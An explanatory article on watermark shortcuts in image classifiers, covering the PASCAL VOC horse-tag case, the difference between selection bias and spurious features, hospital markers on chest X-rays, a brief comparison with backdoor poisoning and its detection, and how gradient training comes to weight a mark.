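# Watermarks as Spurious Features in Image Classifiers: Selection Bias, Shortcuts and Biased Predictions

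## What a watermark shortcut is, and the case of the horse photographs

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "horse" or "car". Some pictures carry a watermark, which is text, a logo or a tag laid over the image to show its owner or source. If watermarks appear much more often on pictures of one class than on the rest, a classifier can learn to recognise the watermark instead of the object, a fault called a watermark shortcut. The classifier then gives right answers while the watermark and object appear together, but makes mistakes when one appears without the other. The best-known example involves pictures of horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers.

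### How a classifier learns, and what its test measures

Nobody writes down rules for what a horse looks like. People collect images and label each one, and a training program then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its weights, until the answers agree with the labels. A loss function measures the disagreement: it gives a large number when the classifier scores the right label low, and a small one when it scores the right label high. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss over the training images as small as possible:

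$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the classifier with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. Nothing in this formula refers to animals, so the classifier can use any pattern of pixels that lowers the sum. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) warns, in the same notation, that if some part $z$ of the image goes with the label throughout the training data, training may settle on a function $g(z)$ of that part alone.

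A low loss on the training images proves little by itself, because a classifier with enough weights can memorise them. So developers hold back some of the labelled images as a test set and score the classifier on those. They usually split a single collection at random, so the score measures how well the classifier does on new images of the same kind, rather than how well it recognises horses in general.

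A core feature is a property of the image that is part of what the label means, such as the horse's body for "horse". A spurious feature, such as a photographer's tag, is correlated with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. It becomes a shortcut only when a trained model relies on it. A model that gets right answers on its test set by using a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was reacting to its questioners' involuntary movements.

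### The tag in the corner

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge was a yearly competition in recognising objects. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues report in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that they downloaded 500,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr for the 2007 edition, and that annotators labelled 9,963 of them for twenty classes of object. Horses appear in 287 of the 5,011 images for training and validation, and in 274 of the 4,952 test images. For each class, an entrant's program had to give every test image a confidence score for containing an object of that class.

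The organisers scored each class by average precision. Sort the test images by confidence, highest first, and read down the list. At any point, precision is the share of images so far that really contain a horse, and recall is the share of all horse images that the list has reached. Average precision takes eleven levels of recall, finds the best precision $p$ at or beyond each level, and averages the results:

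$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{r \in \{0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,1\}} \max_{\tilde r \ge r} p(\tilde r)$$

A program that put all 274 horse images at the top would score 100%. Since horses make up only 5.5% of the test set, a random order would score well under 10%.

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two programs on this test set. The older, a Fisher vector classifier, describes the edges and textures in many small patches of an image and summarises them in one long list of numbers that records how the patches differ from typical patches learned from the training data. A linear classifier then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for the class. The newer was a deep neural network, a program of many stacked layers. Its makers had first trained it on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, and Bach and colleagues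 then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on PASCAL images.

Their results for four of the classes, and the mean over all twenty, were these (average precision, in per cent):

| Class | Fisher vector | Deep network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 1.15 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 6.32 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 24.46 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 | 34.87 |
| All twenty | 59.99 | 72.12 | 12.13 |

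The older method scored far below the newer one on sheep and birds, but nearly as well on horses. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that the two programs recognised horses about equally well.

Bach and colleagues then computed heatmaps, which show how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction, by tracing the score back to the pixels. For a typical horse photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was almost entirely concentrated in the bottom-left corner, where a small copyright tag was visible on close inspection. Its average heatmap over a sample of horse images also highlighted that corner.

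Four years later, much the same group of researchers returned to the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). They searched the dataset and found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of the horse images, or roughly 110 photographs by the organisers' counts. All the tagged images came from one horse-themed picture site. No one had reported the tags in the years since 2007, although the annotators had worked together in one place from written guidelines and one of the organisers had afterwards checked every annotation. The guidelines were about objects, and Lapuschkin and colleagues suppose that the people checking looked at the horses rather than the tags.

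The classifier also gave weight to the hurdles in the many other horse pictures that came from show-jumping events. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heatmaps and found four ways the classifier arrived at "horse": from the horse with its rider, from hurdles and other riding equipment, from the tag in upright pictures, and from the tag in wide pictures.

If a fifth of the horse images carry the tag and no other images do, a program that detected the tag perfectly and ranked all other images at random would score roughly 30% average precision. The real classifier scored 80%, so the other fifty points must have come from the hurdles, the riders and, to some degree, the horses. Saying that the classifier "relied on the tag" therefore means that the tag could determine the answer where it was present, not that the classifier used nothing else.

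### Taking the tag away and putting it on a car

A heatmap is indirect evidence, since the method that produces it may be wrong. A better test is to change only the tag and check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

Lapuschkin and colleagues first edited the tag out of a horse photograph that the Fisher vector classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier no longer detected a horse, and the bright patch disappeared from the corner of its heatmap while the rest stayed the same. The deep network's prediction barely changed, and its heatmap stayed the same.

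They then made four pictures: a horse photograph from the dataset with its tag, the same photograph with the tag edited out, a Ferrari on a green meadow, and the same car picture with the horse pictures' tag pasted in. The Fisher vector classifier found a horse in both tagged pictures and in neither untagged one, whether or not a horse was present. The untagged car stood on grass, so grass alone was not enough to produce "horse".

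The paper describes the car's label as changing from "car" to "horse". But the classifier has twenty separate yes-or-no detectors, one per class, because one photograph can contain both a horse and a car. More precisely, then, the edit changed the horse detector's output from no to yes.

### Why the test set hid the fault

The organisers had divided one collection of photographs in half. According to Everingham and Winn (2007) in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*, the manual for entrants, one half was for training and validation and the other for testing, with each class about equally common in both. That is good practice, but it also meant that about a fifth of the horse images in each half had a tag. A classifier that learned from the first half to treat a tag as a sign of a horse could therefore use that rule just as successfully on the second.

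The test images can be divided into four groups by label and by the spurious feature, which here is whether the image has a tag. About 55 images had a horse and a tag, about 220 had a horse but no tag, and nearly 4,700 had neither. The fourth group, tagged images without a horse, had few members or none because the tags appeared only on the horse pictures. The tagged Ferrari belongs to this group. A test score cannot reflect mistakes on images that the test set does not contain.

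Mistakes on untagged horses do count against the score, but they disappear into an average. If $p$ is the share of horse images with a tag, then at any given cut-off

$$R = p\,R_{\text{tag}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{no tag}}$$

where $R$ is the recall over all horse images and the other two are the recalls in each group. To take invented numbers, suppose a classifier finds every tagged horse and three quarters of the untagged ones. With $p = 0.2$ its recall is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.80$. The developer sees 80%, and cannot tell this classifier from one that finds 80% of both kinds.

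This is not overfitting in the ordinary sense. An overfitted model has memorised accidental details of its training images, so it scores well on them and poorly on the test images. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, a genetics paper on the same problem in programs that classify mutations, makes this distinction. When the misleading pattern is present in both training and test data, a model can exploit it on both, and the usual precautions against overfitting do not help. Lapuschkin and colleagues do write that their classifier had "overfitted" PASCAL VOC, but they put the word in quotation marks. It fits if it means that the classifier suited the whole dataset, including the test half, better than it suited images from elsewhere. Pathak and colleagues list test sets of this kind among the causes of the Clever Hans effect, because such a split leaves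 the bias in both the training and test data and so masks it.

### How far the evidence reaches

The edits are convincing evidence that the tag could decide the classifier's answer, but only for a handful of pictures that the researchers selected. The case leaves open how often this happened, because there is no count across the whole dataset of how many tagged horses the classifier fails to recognize when the tag is removed, or how many cars, boats and sofas it labels as horses when a tag is added.

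Lapuschkin and colleagues split all the horse images in the test set into those with a tag and those without, and compared recall. The Fisher vector classifier did considerably better on the tagged images, while the tag made little difference to the network. The images were unedited, so the tagged ones, which all came from one site, might simply have been easier to classify. The network's result is evidence against this, since easier pictures should have helped it too. Still, the same analysis shows that a difference between groups can come from a third property that nobody set out to measure. Hurdles also seemed to help the network, yet its heatmaps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees, not the hurdles. Horses photographed from the front in mid-jump have a characteristic upright shape that appears together with hurdles, so the shape may have helped the network instead.

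The predictions in this literature go beyond the data. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect that their classifier would probably fail to detect horses in real use, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that predictors of this kind will certainly fail there, because real horses have no copyright sign on them. But four fifths of the horses in the test set had no copyright sign either. If the classifier could not detect horses without one, its score would have been nearer 30% than 80%. It remains unclear how well it would detect a horse in a field with neither a copyright sign nor a hurdle, and the papers give no figure for that case.

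The experiment cannot establish why the network relied less on the tags than the Fisher vector classifier did, because the two differed in several ways at once. Bach and colleagues trained the Fisher vector classifier on the 2007 edition of the dataset and fine-tuned the network on the 2012 edition, then tested both on 2007. If the later images had fewer tags, the network had less opportunity to learn them. The network had also been trained first on ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses, and Lapuschkin and colleagues partly credit this earlier training. They also point to the design of the Fisher vector classifier, which divides each image into eight overlapping areas, from the whole picture down to quarters, and keeps a separate set of numbers for each. It can therefore give weight to a texture specifically when it appears in the bottom-left quarter. Bach and colleagues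 had instead pointed to the network's depth and to its having many classes to learn at once.

Deep networks may also learn this shortcut. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), Bykov, Müller and colleagues trained a different deep network, VGG16, on the 2007 edition, the same data that misled the Fisher vector classifier. They made many slightly different versions of the network by switching off random units, computed a heatmap for each, and kept only what counted in favour of "horse" in at least 95% of them. The tag in the bottom-left corner was still there. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a deep network learned to distinguish PASCAL horses, treated as anomalies, from ImageNet pictures. Its heatmaps also highlighted watermarks, as well as the bars that horses jump over. Both results rest on heatmaps of unedited example images, so they are weaker evidence than the Ferrari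 test.

### Two kinds of error, and an order of work

A watermark shortcut causes two kinds of error. The classifier accepts marked images that do not show the object, as it did with the car, which lowers precision. It also misses unmarked images that do show the object, as it did with the horse whose tag was gone, which lowers recall. How often each error occurs depends on both the model and the images it is used on. In a collection where no image carries the tag, the shortcut can only cause missed horses. If the picture site that tagged the horses began to sell photographs of cars, wrong acceptances could quickly become common. Anyone with an image editor can also cause them deliberately by adding the tag.

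The first step in investigating a suspected watermark shortcut is to trace which marks go with which labels and how the collection of the images produced that correlation. The second is to find out whether the model uses the mark, because a tag in the data may not affect a given model, as with the fine-tuned network, whose answer did not change. The third is to measure the reliance over many images with and without the mark, which was not done in the horse case. Repairing the data or the model makes sense only after this, because without a measurement nobody can tell whether the repair worked. The last step is to test the classifier again on images in which the mark and the label no longer go together. The original test set is unsuitable because the faulty classifier has already passed it.

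## How selection bias differs from a spurious feature

About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC carried a copyright tag, and one classifier relied on it. The link between the tag and horses could have arisen in two ways. The organisers may have collected a much higher proportion of tagged horse pictures than the web as a whole contained. Or a fifth of the horse pictures on Flickr may have carried the tag in 2007, and the organisers sampled them faithfully. People speak of "bias in the data" in both cases, but in the second the collection process distorted nothing.

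Selection bias concerns which images entered the dataset, whereas a spurious feature, such as the tag, is a property of the images themselves. A dataset can have one without the other, and the right fix depends on which it has.

### Collected images and all the others

For each photograph on which someone might use the classifier, let $S=1$ if the collector included it in the dataset and $S=0$ otherwise. Let $Y$ be the label, and let $M=1$ if the image has a watermark and $M=0$ otherwise. The classifier is trained on images whose labels and watermarks follow $P(Y, M \mid S=1)$, but it is used on images where they follow $P(Y, M)$. If these distributions differ because an image's properties affected $S$, the dataset has selection bias. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) defines selection bias this way for medical scans, with the whole image in place of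 $M$.

Selection bias differs from dataset shift, in which a change in the process that produces the images, such as a new scanner, makes later images differ from the training images. With selection bias, that process stays the same, but the collector takes an uneven sample of what it produces.

Bayes' rule connects the two distributions:

$$P(Y, M \mid S=1) = \frac{P(S=1 \mid Y, M)}{P(S=1)}\; P(Y, M)$$

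The fraction measures how over-represented each combination of label and mark is. If the collector takes every combination at the same rate, the fraction is 1 for all of them and the dataset contains them in the correct proportions. Castro and colleagues suspect that this rarely happens unless someone plans for it.

The problem is much older than image classifiers. In a 1979 article on sample selection, the economist James Heckman noted that researchers can observe wages only for people who have jobs. People decide whether to take a job partly based on the wage offered, so a formula fitted only to workers wrongly estimates what everyone else could earn.

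Selection bias is always relative to a population. Even a perfect sample of Flickr photos may poorly represent the photos a riding school takes.

### An invented collection of horses and cars

Suppose there are 100,000 photographs of horses and 100,000 of cars in the world, and 2% of each carry a tag. A tag then gives no information about the label. A search engine ranks an agency's tagged pictures first for the word "horse", so a collector takes 12.25% of the tagged horse photographs and 1% of the photographs in every other group.

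| Group | In the world | Share collected | Collected | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, tag | 2,000 | 12.25% | 245 | 1/12.25 | 20 |
| Horse, no tag | 98,000 | 1% | 980 | 1 | 980 |
| Car, tag | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Car, no tag | 98,000 | 1% | 980 | 1 | 980 |

In the collection, 245 of the 1,225 horse images (20%) have a tag, compared with 2% of the car images. Horses appear in 92% of the 265 tagged images, whereas in the world they would appear in half. Weighting each tagged horse image by 1/12.25 reduces their count from 245 to 20 and the total number of horse images to 1,000, so the tagged share is 2% again.

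What the tag does to an individual prediction follows from the same rule. Let $x$ stand for everything else in the image. If collection depended only on label and tag, then

$$\frac{P(\text{horse} \mid x, M{=}1, S{=}1)}{P(\text{car} \mid x, M{=}1, S{=}1)} = 12.25 \times \frac{P(\text{horse} \mid x, M{=}1)}{P(\text{car} \mid x, M{=}1)}$$

Within the collection, a tag multiplies the odds of "horse" by 12.25. This changes nothing for a sharp picture of a car, because the odds of "horse" are already zero, but it can change the answer for a blurred one. If the shape leaves even odds between horse and car, a tag makes "horse" 92% likely. If the shape favours "car" by ten to one, a tag still raises the probability of "horse" to 55%. These probabilities are correct for the collected images but wrong for images in general.

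The sharp picture illustrates a general result. Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, studied when researchers can recover an undistorted relation from selected data. According to Castro and colleagues, the easiest case is selection by the image alone, because the probability of a label given the whole image is then the same inside and outside the collection. Selection by label and tag is close to this case when the image leaves no doubt about the label, so it would have little effect on a classifier that used all the information in each image. Castro and colleagues add that the training loss is still biased, since it counts over-represented images too often, and real classifiers do not use all the information.

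The weights have limits too. Finding the figure 12.25 requires counting tags in a second sample, drawn in a different way from the collection. Weights also can't fill an empty group, so they would not help if PASCAL VOC contained no tagged cars. And they correct only the size of a group, so the tagged horses here would still all be one agency's pictures. Balancing the classes can't replace weighting, because discarding horses at random until 1,000 remain would leave a fifth of them tagged.

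### Three causal graphs

In a causal graph, an arrow points from each cause to its effect. Three small graphs cover most of the ways a watermark can become associated with a label.

In the invented collection, arrows run from the label and the mark to $S$. Statisticians call a variable with two arrows pointing into it a collider. Selecting only cases with one value of a collider can link its two causes, even if neither affects the other. Miguel Hernán, Sonia Hernández-Díaz and James Robins based their 2004 definition of selection bias in epidemiology on this pattern. The link can run in an unexpected direction. If a collector kept every photograph that showed a horse or carried a tag, and no others, all the cars in the collection would have tags but only 2% of the horses would, so a tag would be evidence for "car".

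Two arrows into $S$ do not guarantee a correlation, however. Write $s_{ym}$ for the rate at which the collector takes images with label $y$ (1 for horse) and mark $m$. Collection multiplies the odds ratio between label and mark by

$$\frac{s_{11}\, s_{00}}{s_{10}\, s_{01}}$$

If a collector takes horses at three times the rate of cars and tagged images at twice the rate of untagged ones, they take tagged horses at six times the rate of untagged cars. The factor is then $6 \times 1 / (3 \times 2) = 1$. The collection has too many horses and too many tags, but label and mark stay unrelated. In the invented collection, the factor is 12.25.

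A common cause gives a different graph, with arrows from the source to the label and from the source to the mark. For example, a website about horses puts its name on every picture, so its pictures show horses and carry the tag. This correlation would exist even in a collection of the entire web. It disappears within each source, because every picture on the horse site has the tag, whatever it shows, and no picture elsewhere does. The PASCAL VOC tags, which all came from one horse-themed site, fit this graph. If the organisers also took too many pictures from that site, selection made an existing correlation stronger.

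In the extreme case, each class in a dataset comes from a different source. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) warns that this can happen with lung scans, with one source supplying the patients who have the disease and another supplying those who don't. It describes unrealistically high accuracy on internal tests as suspicious, and cites a study in which a model's accuracy dropped from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset.

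Finally, the label may cause the watermark. Suppose a seller watermarks only its horse photographs, because people copy them. The correlation then holds within that seller's photographs and those of any other seller with the same habit.

A close parallel in medicine is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The usual measure of a classifier here is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study that found an AUC of 0.940 for collapsed lungs on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out that models using such cues may work in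 many hospitals, because doctors everywhere treat patients in the same way. But in an emergency department, a model that relies on drains could miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

### Either can occur without the other

Selection bias can create a strong correlation that the classifier ignores. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each version they coloured about a fifth of the images of one digit, left everything else white, and trained a small network. Then they coloured the whole validation set. When the digit coloured in training was 0, 3, 6, 7 or 9, accuracy fell from at least 98% to below 30%, and the network tended to answer with that digit. When it was 2 or 4, the network had learned little or no association between the colour and the digit. Each digit had its own colour,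 which may explain part of the difference. Still, equally common marks led to a shortcut in some networks and not in others. The correlation in this experiment came from editing images, but selecting them could have produced the same kind of training set.

Selection bias can also occur without a spurious feature. A collection without Shetland ponies is a biased sample of horses, and a classifier trained on it may fail on these ponies because it had no examples of them. Castro and colleagues give a medical example: dermatologists send a mole for biopsy only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy results as labels leaves out most ordinary moles. Weighting the data or collecting more can help in such cases, but searching the images for a watermark would not.

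Conversely, a representative sample can contain a spurious feature. If a fifth of all horse pictures on the web carried a tag and almost no other pictures did, a collector who sampled web pages at random would get the same pattern. A classifier that used the tag would do well on average on the web but badly on a farmer's own photographs. Sellers' watermarks on ImageNet's pictures of cartons may also reflect how common they are on such pictures across the web.

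Reweighting the data to match real-world proportions doesn't help here, because the proportions are already right. A developer who wants the classifier to ignore the tag has to target a distribution in which tag and label are independent, even if no real population has one. That choice depends on what the classifier is for, and counting images can't settle it. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), an analysis of bias in medical imaging, recommends resisting spurious correlations because they are likely to change between training and use. The chest drain example suggests that this reason is too narrow. The link between drains and collapsed lungs could stay the same for decades, and a classifier that relied on it would still fail the patients who most need a diagnosis.

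### How the terms vary between authors

Researchers use "selection bias" to mean different things. Castro and colleagues use "sample selection bias" for any uneven data collection, but say that the "classic" selection bias is the collider case. Under epidemiologists' narrower definition, a dataset that is missing a breed of horse does not necessarily have selection bias.

Computer vision researchers more often say "dataset bias". Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros made the term prominent in 2011 with a task in which a classifier names the dataset an image comes from. They counted selection as one cause of dataset bias, alongside others such as photographers' habits in framing an object. Liu and He repeated the task in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) with datasets chosen for their size and variety, and modern networks still identified the source of individual images very accurately.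 *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) examines how these datasets differ, and uses "bias" for a dataset's uneven coverage of the world's objects and concepts.

Correctly identifying which source an image came from proves only that images carry traces of their origin. Knowing the source would not help predict the label if every source had the same mix of classes.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses the terms "artifact in the dataset" and "spurious correlates" for the horse tags. Zech and colleagues, whose markers have a similar causal graph, use "confounding", the standard statistical term for the effect of a common cause. None of these terms is wrong, but readers have to work out whether each one refers to the data collection, the feature or the model's use of the feature.

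### Hospital markers on chest X-rays

Technicians often place a small metal token in the corner of a chest X-ray to show left or right. Tokens differ between hospitals, so a token can reveal the source of an image as well as a photographer's tag does. It is not strictly a watermark, since it marks a side of the body rather than an owner.

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in a network of Indiana hospitals. Ranking images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the others, so counting ties as half gives an AUC of $(1 + 0.91 - 0.20)/2 \approx 0.86$.

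A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as networks trained at just one of the hospitals. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana. The combined score was therefore high in good part because the network could tell the two hospitals apart.

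The researchers then tested this explanation by drawing five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
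| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Zech and colleagues deliberately created selection bias by choosing patients according to both hospital and diagnosis. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on. The decline on images from Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia and each score could easily be off by 0.08 or more.

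The metal token was probably not essential for identifying the hospital. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, and its heatmaps highlighted the token. But when the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 squares, about 36 squares per image were each sufficient to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Painting over the token would therefore have left many other clues to the hospital, such as differences in image processing.

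A single hospital's data can also contain spurious features. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different makers, and one department's images had inverted colours and distinctive text, which the researchers noticed only when they reviewed the images by hand.

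The hospital affected how images were labelled as well as which patients were in the data. Mount Sinai's images came mostly from portable scanners, which were used for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The labelling program there also counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. An image's source can therefore be correlated with a label partly because radiologists there mention the condition more readily.

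### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, confirmed that an X-ray's source is still easy to identify. They trained a network to tell which of four large public collections an image came from. It was correct for about 90% of the images from Stanford's collection, CheXpert, and nearly all those from the other three, compared with 25% for guessing. They suggest text markers as one likely cue, along with scanners and image processing, but did not separate the effects of these cues.

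They also trained seven kinds of network on each collection and tested them on the others. ResNet-50, a common network, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.846 on CheXpert but only 0.341 on a Boston collection. The drop shouldn't be attributed entirely to markers, because some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Two radiologists who reviewed 120 images from each of these two collections agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels.

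A drop in accuracy at a new hospital does not prove that a classifier relied on a shortcut, because its scores may have shifted instead. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained only on NIH images, so no difference between hospitals could serve as a cue. Averaged over the findings that the datasets shared, the AUC of one network fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Vietnam. Its cut-off scores transferred much worse. It detected 42.4% of the cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford images well.

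A marker can be so closely tied to other features of a scanner's images that nobody can tell which one a classifier uses. Pedersen and colleagues studied PadChest, a Spanish collection in which images from one make of scanner carry an "R" in the corner. In their training data, 29 of 34,683 images from that make showed a collapsed lung, compared with 219 of 34,439 from the other make, a rate more than seven times as high as the first. They attached small classifiers to successive layers of a medical network and recorded how confident each one was. Confidence jumped in an early layer. Previous experiments had found that networks pick up noise spread over the whole image in early layers and marks in one place in late layers. The early jump therefore suggested scanner noise, but the test set had only four positive images from the make with the "R", so they did not conclude whether the network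 used the noise or the letter. Separating the two would take images from that make without the letter, or images from another make with it.

Breast imaging researchers have also used the naming test. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) prepares images from three datasets identically, then trains a network to name the dataset. Any success must come from traces that the preparation failed to remove. Such checks are not yet routine. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, which tests a COVID-19 classifier at an outside hospital, acknowledges that it did not test the classifier with markers, borders or everything outside the lungs masked.

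*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists text annotations among the usual shortcuts and notes that additional data does not necessarily help. More images from the same sources, taken in the same way, only estimate $P(Y, M \mid S=1)$ more precisely.

### Natural marks and planted ones

The horse tags and the hospitals' metal tokens were accidentally correlated with labels, but an attacker can deliberately create such a correlation by planting a mark. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern to training images of many classes and changes their labels to a single target class. The trained model then predicts that class whenever the pattern appears. In a causal graph of this attack, an arrow runs from the mark to the recorded label.

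Anders and colleagues explain why natural marks influence a model less than backdoor patterns do. A tag on a horse photograph appears together with a horse, so the model can get the right answer without the tag. When a backdoor pattern is added to a picture of a ship or a frog labeled "airplane", only the pattern predicts the label, so it has to outweigh everything else in the picture.

To compare the two, they made two versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the same grey patch of three by three pixels. For the imitation of a natural mark they put the patch on 25% of the airplanes and left the labels alone. For the backdoor they put it on 10% of all the images and changed the label of each to "airplane". They trained a simple network on each version and then applied an existing method for detecting backdoors, which works on the network's internal description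 of each image, a list of numbers $a(x_i)$. Within one class, the method finds the direction $v$ in which these descriptions vary most and scores each image by its distance from the average $\hat a$ along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((a(x_i) - \hat a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

High scores should indicate the marked images. The scores separated marked from unmarked images perfectly for the backdoor (AUC 1.0), but hardly better than chance for the imitated natural mark (AUC about 0.5).

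The method looks for images that do not fit their class rather than for the patch itself, so a frog labelled "airplane" stands out more than an airplane with a grey patch. The number of altered images also favoured detection of the backdoor. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so 10% of all images is about as many as the whole airplane class. If the researchers chose these images evenly across classes, nearly half of the images labelled "airplane" showed something else. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of changing the labels from the effect of altering so many images. It does show that passing a standard backdoor check is no evidence that a dataset is free of natural watermarks.

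An investigator can find natural marks by searching the training data, whereas an attacker's images are usually gone by the time anyone inspects the model. Deciding what counts as a natural mark takes judgement, as Anders and colleagues also note, because it depends on what the label is supposed to mean.

### From the source of the correlation to the remedy

Real datasets often combine several of these causes. Every form of weighting during training needs a target, and the cause of the correlation determines what that target should be.

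| Source of the correlation | How to recognise it | Remedy it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The collector favoured certain combinations of label and mark | The correlation is absent from a second sample, drawn without regard to label or mark | Weight images by the inverse of their collection rate; collect new images for empty groups |
| Label and mark share a source, such as a website, hospital or scanner | The correlation weakens or vanishes within each source | Take every class from every source in the same proportions; test on a source absent from training |
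| People add the mark because of the label | The correlation persists within each source, and those who make the images can explain the custom | Collect or edit images that break the link; weighting back to the world's proportions will not help |
| An attacker added the mark and changed the labels | Marked images show something other than their label | Remove the images or restore their labels, then retrain |

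## Why training makes use of a watermark

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 photographs of horses, 200 of them with a photographer's tag, and 1,000 photographs of cars, 20 of them with the same tag. The rule "tagged means horse, untagged means car" gets only 1,180 of the 2,000 images right, or 59%. That rule is too inaccurate to use alone, but training still makes use of the tag because any evidence that lowers the loss on some images lowers the average loss, even though only one image in nine has a tag.

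### How much a tag adds to the score

The classifier gives each image a logit $z$ for "horse" and converts it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a logit of 0 means a probability of 50%. The usual loss, called log-loss or cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$ for a horse and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a car. Its average is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so a classifier that minimises it must weigh evidence according to Bayes' rule.

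If the tag is independent of everything else in the image within each class, Bayes' rule is a simple sum of logits:

$$z = z_{\text{object}} + \ln\frac{P(\text{tag} \mid \text{horse})}{P(\text{tag} \mid \text{car})}$$

A tag adds $\ln(0.20/0.02) = +2.30$. If there is no tag, the same rule adds $\ln(0.80/0.98) = -0.20$.

If a blurred car's shape gives it a logit of −1.5, the classifier assigns "horse" a probability of 18%. Adding a tag raises the logit to +0.8, or 69%, and the classifier labels the car a horse. A horse without a tag loses only 0.20, which changes the label only if the classifier was almost undecided. In a classifier that weighs the evidence correctly, a mark on a minority of one class therefore causes mostly false positives and few false negatives.

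### The pull on the tag's weight

Training does not calculate these ratios. It starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient gives that direction: it measures how much the loss changes when a weight rises slightly. Let $w$ be the weight on the tag, let $m_i$ be 1 if image $i$ has a tag and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be 1 for a horse and 0 for a car. For the log-loss summed over all images,

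$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_i m_i\,(p_i - y_i)$$

Untagged images contribute nothing to the sum. If every prediction starts at 0.5, each tagged horse contributes −0.5 and each tagged car +0.5, so the gradient is $-100 + 10 = -90$. Because the gradient is negative, raising $w$ lowers the loss, so training raises $w$.

Suppose the classifier has already learned to tell horses from cars by shape, and assigns a horse probability of 0.95 to the tagged horses and 0.05 to the tagged cars. The gradient is then $200 \times (-0.05) + 20 \times 0.05 = -9$, a tenth of what it was. A well-learned core feature weakens the gradient toward using the mark, because the tagged horses have little loss left to remove. This may partly explain why the horse tag hardly affected the network already trained on ImageNet. But the gradient doesn't disappear. It is still −1.8 at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01,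 and the log-loss never quite reaches zero.

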